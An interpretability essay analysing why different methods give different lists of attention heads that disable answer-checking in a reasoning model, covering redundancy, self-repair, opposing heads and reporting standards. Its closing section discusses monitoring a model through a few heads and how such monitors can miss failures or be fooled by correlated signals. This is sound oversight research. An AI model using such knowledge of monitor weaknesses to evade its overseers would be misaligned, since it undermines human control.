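In the 1.5B model, removing the emergent heads lowered the AIME and AMC scores, but removing the base model's heads lowered the AMC score more. The AIME drop from 30.0 to 26.6 equals one problem out of 30. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME score by 13 points. After supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, removing about ten emergent heads sharply lowered scores on every test, often to near zero.

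None of these experiments shows that an emergent head verifies anything. The prompts contrast two styles of answering rather than correct and incorrect results, and the ablations measure only final answers. The study cites *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* for heads linked to verification, but that paper's labels group checking with changes of method.

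One of its examples does contain a check. A fine-tuned model correctly found that the largest value of an expression was 540, but then wrote "But wait, hold on", started to check its calculation and reached a wrong answer. The study did not trace this failure to any head.

### The search for replications

No other group appears to have published a replication of the three-head result or the seven lists since the paper came out in April 2025. The closest studies of reasoning models, including Zhang and colleagues' work on reasoning-focus heads, define their heads differently.

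Bogdan and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with its base model. Their results suggest that receiver heads' attention is more concentrated in the reasoning model, which fits the idea that training sharpens existing heads. Lee and colleagues used the same 14B model, so it would be useful to check how many receiver heads are among their 351.

More recent work has located heads for other steps in a chain of thought. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) gave four models logic puzzles made up of facts and rules, along with solved examples in a fixed symbolic format. At each step, the model had to choose which proven facts to use, decide when it had enough, and pick a rule.

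The researchers changed one fact or rule so that a different choice became correct, then patched activations from the original prompt into the altered one. Patching at the changed words identified heads that read the information, while patching at the token just before the choice identified heads, generally in later layers, that determine the choice. Zeroing about 3% of all heads, chosen this way, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to nearly zero in all four models, while zeroing a random 3% did much less damage.

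Some of these heads match a rule's conditions against facts the model has already derived, which is similar to matching a result against a target. But they are not verification heads, because they help choose the next step rather than check a finished one.

The same method would suit CountDown. For an attempt that gives 28, two prompts could differ only in whether the target is 28 or 34. Patching each candidate head at the target and then at the verdict would show which heads read the target and which use it to accept or reject the result. The method would also test the other heads, including those that the attention filter excludes.

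## Why the methods disagree and what follows for localisation

Two different lists of heads can both be correct. Suppose verification needs head A together with either B or C. For example, A might fetch the target number, while B and C can each compare it with the result. Removing A stops the check, and so does removing both B and C. The sets {A} and {B, C} share no heads, and neither includes an unnecessary one.

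### Sets that break a behaviour and sets that produce it

In the same example, {A, B} and {A, C} are sufficient sets, because verification still works when only the heads in either set are on. {A} and {B, C} are disabling sets.

Every disabling set shares at least one head with every sufficient set. Otherwise, removing the disabling set would leave a sufficient set intact, and verification would have to both fail and succeed. A researcher who finds a disabling set therefore knows that verification needs at least one of its heads, but not which heads are enough for verification to work.

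The seven CountDown lists are disabling sets, whereas the circuits that Bertolazzi and colleagues found for simple sums are sufficient sets. These two kinds of set can be very different. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five heads badly damaged a model's arithmetic, but preliminary experiments that kept such heads and removed most of the others also gave poor results. Nobody has tested whether L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10 could carry out the check with the other candidate heads turned off.

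### One rule that fits six of the seven lists

The logic of A, B and C goes a long way towards explaining the CountDown lists. Take an invented rule, under which the model accepts a correct attempt as long as at least one of these routes is intact:

- L17H14 alone
- L17H11 together with L22H14
- L17H10 together with either L19H8 or L22H14

The next table applies the rule to the printed order of each list. It shows which route would fail last and how many heads a researcher would have to disable before it did.

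| List | Last route to fail | Heads needed under the rule | Heads on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation 8, N = 50 | L17H14 | 15 | 15 |
| Equation 8, N = 100 | L17H11 with L22H14 | 6 | 6 |
| Equation 8, N = 200 | L17H10 with L19H8 or L22H14 | 3 | 3 |
| Equation 8, N = 300 | L17H10 with L22H14 | 12 | 12 |
| Density | L17H11 with L22H14 | 8 | 8 |
| Gate-and-up | L17H10 with L19H8 | 17 | 17 |
| Probe | L17H14 | 9 | 17 |

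The rule comes from the lists, so its fit to them is not evidence that it is true. But the fit does show that a single mechanism with five heads could produce lists this different, because each method ranks the five heads in a different order.

Other rules fit the table equally well. For example, L21H7 could replace L22H14 in the route through L17H10. If a researcher disabled only L17H14, L19H8 and L22H14, the model would reject correct answers under the original rule, but under the alternative, L17H10 and L21H7 would keep the check going. Both rules predict that L17H14, L17H10 and L22H14 are a second set of three heads that would stop the check if disabled, which researchers could test on the existing 300 problems.

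### Whether a circuit explanation can be unique

Méloux and colleagues raised this problem for mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), where they ask whether its explanations are identifiable. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every rival explanation of the same kind. Sheng and Fu, in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), cite this paper among several works on circuits that differ but preserve a behaviour equally well. In another of those works, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalise overlap during the search to find circuits that share few parts. They argue that structurally distinct circuits can support the same task within a single language model.

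The A, B, C example has this property, since {A, B} and {A, C} are both sufficient and equally correct. A researcher who found only {A, B} would correctly describe one route but wrongly predict that removing B stops the check.

One response is to describe the mechanism more coarsely. Sheng and Fu cite 2024 work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that algorithms and types of component can persist through training and across model sizes even when the individual heads change. "One head fetches the target and another compares it" could therefore be a stable description even if the list of heads is not. However, Geiger and colleagues showed that the same network can have several valid higher-level descriptions, so a coarser description isn't necessarily unique.

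Another response is that some uses don't require the set of heads to be unique. A researcher who wants to switch off verification needs only one set that reliably works, but predicting what happens when some other heads fail requires knowing about the alternative sets too.

### Redundancy and self-repair

In the A, B, C example, C does the same thing whether B is on or off. With self-repair, a later component changes its behaviour after an earlier one has gone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads in models ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the score (logit) of the correct next word with the change in the head's own direct effect (DE) on that score:

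$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. It sometimes overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair has nothing to do with backup heads. Before producing its scores, a model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that depends on the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains is amplified:

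$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they set its output to zero.

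The CountDown experiments also set outputs to zero, but this final rescaling cannot restore a verdict, because it multiplies the scores of "this" and "not" by the same factor, so whichever was higher stays higher. Other heads or neurons would have to change their outputs to restore it.

L17H14, L17H11 and L17H10 can't repair one another at the same verdict because they are in the same layer, where each reads the residual stream before any of them has written to it. If the model keeps accepting correct answers until all three are off, the heads must already overlap in normal operation, as B and C do. L19H8 and L22H14 are in later layers and could respond when those heads are turned off. Recording their outputs at the verdict with L17H14 on and then off would show whether they do.

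Lee and colleagues suspect compensation of this kind in the 14B model, but they don't report how the remaining heads' outputs changed. Ordinary redundancy could explain the weak effect of their 10% threshold just as well.

Redundancy also affects search methods that don't rank heads by attention or weights. *Compressed Sensing* disables random subsets of heads, records the model's accuracy each time, and fits a linear model to estimate each head's share of the lost accuracy. The method needed as few as 100 evaluations on a model with 1,024 heads. It assumes that the effects of removing heads roughly add up, and treats interactions between heads as noise.

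The heads' effects are not additive in the A, B, C example. Suppose each head is off in 10% of the trials, independently of the others. Switching off A then lowers the average success rate by 99 percentage points, because B or C is nearly always on. Switching off B lowers it by only 9 points, because C is usually still on. A linear method would easily find A but could miss B and C, even though switching off both is just as damaging as switching off A.

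### Heads that push towards the wrong answer

Disabling more heads sometimes had less effect, which redundancy can't explain. In the CountDown model, disabling the first nine heads on the probe list was not enough, although disabling just three of them was. In the 14B model, disabling 351 heads worked better than disabling 552.

Heads that oppose the right answer could produce such results. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied problems that repeat a simple step many times, such as following a state through 50 actions. It found heads that strengthened the wrong continuation and suppressed the right one at the positions where models most often made mistakes. Removing just one of these heads often restored the correct prediction.

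They turned this into a correction method that detects uncertain predictions and uses a small trained network to choose which head to disable. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven tasks by 6.8 percentage points. When they gave the method the exact locations of the errors, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. The smaller gain is more realistic, because the locations of errors aren't known when a model is deployed.

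Ablating more heads can have less effect if one of them is an opposing head. In an invented example, three supporting heads each add 2 to the model's preference for "this", an opposing head subtracts 3, and the rest of the model subtracts 1.

| Heads switched off | Preference for "this" | Verdict on a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | this |
| Two supporting heads | −2 | not |
| Two supporting heads and the opposing head | +1 | this |

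An opposing head in the CountDown model isn't necessarily making a mistake. Most attempts miss the target, so a head that always pushes towards "not" is usually right. Researchers could test this by disabling the other six of the first nine heads on the probe list and checking whether the model begins to accept wrong answers. Li and colleagues studied cases where the model was wrong, whereas the CountDown test covers only verdicts that were right before the intervention. Their work therefore shows that opposing heads exist, but not that they caused either odd result.

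### The effect of shared weights

L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14 all share one set of key and value weights, which would be unlikely if they had been picked at random from the 33 candidates. There are 5,456 ways to pick three of those candidates, and only five sets of three among the 29 named heads share weights. Even if three of the four unnamed candidates also shared weights with L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14, the probability of randomly picking three heads that share weights would be below 1%.

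But Equation 8 uses the value weights, so it may give similar scores to heads that share them. The order of the lists suggests that several rankings tend to do this. Excluding the three-head list, where all the heads share weights, heads from the same group appear next to each other 12 times across the remaining six lists, compared with an average of 5.5 if each list were shuffled. Heads from the same layer but different groups are neighbours three times, compared with an expected 4.3. The similarity therefore seems to follow the shared weights rather than the layer, although the lists are too closely related to count as six separate tests.

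The clustering may also reflect what the heads do. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) disabled the 32 heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B one at a time and measured the model's accuracy on GSM8K. Disabling some heads lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points, while disabling most others had little or no effect. The effects were similar for heads that shared key and value weights. The evidence is a chart of one layer, without a statistical test. *Compressed Sensing* also found maths heads that shared weights in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, the model Lee and colleagues started from.

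Heads with similar effects are not necessarily interchangeable. If the heads in a group could fully replace each other, removing one would do little harm. In Qwen3-8B, removing one head from an important group was very damaging, so the others evidently didn't compensate for its loss. In the CountDown model, disabling L17H14 alone did not give a perfect score, so other heads may have partly replaced it.

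A direct test would be to replace the whole group's value vector for the target with one from a prompt that has a different target, while keeping the attention patterns fixed. If the model then rejected correct answers, that would be good evidence that these heads bring the target into the comparison through their shared weights. If the verdicts didn't change, the heads might matter for some other reason, such as a constant output.

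### Ties, units and measures of overlap

Some disagreement, and some agreement, comes from how researchers compare results. Sheng and Fu trained networks with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They compared the circuits in an ordinary network with those in a version trained with 75% of its weights forced to zero. The circuits were sufficient sets, and the study did not compare methods.

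Sheng and Fu ranked the heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through each one, then compared the top ten in the two networks. The Jaccard overlap was 0.67 in cases that both networks solved. But many heads had the same count, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.03, so most of the apparent agreement came from how the software numbered the heads.

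A different score, calculated from individual weights and with no ties at the cut-off, gave an overlap of 0.006, barely above the 0.005 expected by chance. But removing the highest-ranked weights did more damage than removing matched random weights in 16 of 18 cases. Both networks therefore had parts that mattered, although their important heads were in different positions.

High overlap should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on the same network and compared groups of connections, the overlap was about 0.8, but random selections of the same size in the sparse network gave about 0.76.

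Near-ties are a more plausible explanation for the CountDown lists than exact ties, which are unlikely because the scores are continuous and all the lists come from one network. If ten candidates have almost the same score, a small change in the probe or in the number of neurons could reorder them without meaningfully changing what the score measures. Publishing the scores for all 33 heads would show how large the gaps are.

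### A small core, many routes or different properties

The disagreement has three plausible explanations. The model may rely on a small core of heads that the rankings identify with varying amounts of noise. It may instead use a distributed mechanism that can be broken by disabling any one of many sets of heads. Or the methods may be measuring different properties of heads, such as where they read, what they write and what information they encode.

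The small-core reading explains why the lists from Equation 8 end once they include all three of L17H10, L17H11 and L17H14. *Compressed Sensing* provides a precedent in Llama-3.1-8B, where two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, accounted for a 35-point drop on GSM8K, most of the drop from disabling five heads. An earlier study found that one of these two heads tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

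The researchers compared their method with one that tests every head separately. With 300 evaluations, the two methods agreed on 67% of the top two heads on average, but on only 27% of the top ten. One would expect this if a few heads matter a lot and the order of the rest is mostly noise.

The density and gate-and-up lists are the main evidence against a core of exactly three heads. Turning off the heads on either list disables verification, even though one of the three stays on. The core would have to be smaller, perhaps L17H14 alone, with other heads as partial backups.

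A distributed mechanism fits those two lists better. It also fits the 14B model, which often corrected its verdict in the next sentence and for which the smallest set Lee and colleagues report has 351 heads. But it doesn't explain why L17H14 is on every CountDown list, or why removing only three of 576 heads is enough. A model with many independent routes should be harder to disable. The two models may differ, since reinforcement learning on a single puzzle could have concentrated a mechanism that is spread out in a general reasoning model.

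Evidence from outside CountDown strongly supports the idea that the methods measure different properties. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* ranked the heads of 17 models in several ways on an abstract pattern-completion task. Removing the heads with the largest effects in activation patching lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing random heads. The largest gap over random removal was 21 points for the heads that encoded the pattern most abstractly, and 13 points for the heads whose activity most resembled human brain recordings.

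Attention was an especially poor guide to the importance of heads that attended mainly to the symbol occurring only once in the pattern. Removing 800 such heads from Llama-3.1-70B reduced its accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically reduced it to below 50%. A head can therefore attend to the most distinctive part of a problem without contributing much to the solution.

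The CountDown lists could differ, however, even if the methods all measured the same property. Equation 8 measures one property whether it averages over 50 neurons or 300, yet the two settings share only one head in their top eight. Turning off heads in the order of any CountDown ranking eventually disabled verification, whereas turning them off in order of attention to the distinctive symbol did less harm than turning off random heads. The attention filter had already removed most of the heads that might have shown a sharper difference between reading and writing.

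For the CountDown model, the evidence best fits a small core of heads centred on L17H14, with other heads acting as partial backups and noise in the rankings. This judgement is tentative because it relies on the order of the printed lists and on success rates that the paper reports only at the stopping point.

Testing all 5,456 sets of three candidates would provide much better evidence. Each test needs only the model's next word at the verdict, so 300 problems would require about 1.6 million short predictions. If only a few sets worked and they had heads in common, the core would be small. If many unrelated sets worked, that would suggest a distributed mechanism. If the model had separate heads for reading and comparing, each working set should remove all the heads that do one of those jobs.

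### What a paper can claim from one list

A single list of heads supports the claim that disabling those heads together, at this point in the text, makes this model reject correct answers on this test. Lee and colleagues claim little more than this when they describe their heads as a critical component rather than a full circuit.

Stronger claims need different experiments. Showing that every head on a list contributes requires switching each one back on. Showing that these are *the* verification heads requires searching for other sets that disable verification when switched off, including sets outside the attention filter. Showing that they carry out the check requires evidence that their outputs depend on whether the result matches the target, and that the verdict depends on this difference in their outputs. Showing that they are sufficient requires keeping them on while switching off the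 alternatives.

Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state the extraction rule, the stopping threshold, the tie-breaking rule, the random baseline and the unit of comparison. For a disabling set, it would also help to report the success rate after each head is added.

### Monitoring a model through a few heads

Lee and colleagues hoped that work like theirs might make it possible to monitor a model's internal states when its chain of thought is unreliable. A disabling set is useful for this because every working route passes through at least one of its heads. If none of those heads is contributing, the check should not be working. In the A, B, C example, a monitor could watch B and C and raise an alarm when both are inactive.

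Activity in one of these heads is much weaker evidence that a check has happened. If B is active but A is not, the monitor detects a signal even though verification has failed. A monitor that watches only B would make the opposite mistake, raising an alarm whenever C was active instead of B.

"Inactive" is also hard to define for a real head, because a constant output can be large without containing information about the result. The monitor would have to track the part of the output that changes between matching and non-matching attempts, which nobody has isolated for the CountDown heads. Even then, it would detect only a comparison with the target, so it would miss the CountDown model's arithmetic errors.

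Good performance on ordinary text would not be enough to validate such a monitor. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained language models to report their own internal signals, such as the activation of a particular neuron. After standard fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on natural text. But when they changed a signal directly, the reports often did not change to match, especially for signals in late layers, because the models had learned to infer the signal from something correlated with it. Training on altered signals corrected most of this mismatch.

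A monitor for verification could have the same fault if it relied on, for example, the length of an attempt or how many attempts had already failed. Researchers could test for this by replacing the heads' outputs on a correct attempt with their outputs on a failed one, and checking whether the monitor's reading and the model's verdict change together. It matters that the outputs come from real failed attempts, because Tang and colleagues found that natural and artificially inserted signals reached the report through overlapping but distinct sets of heads.
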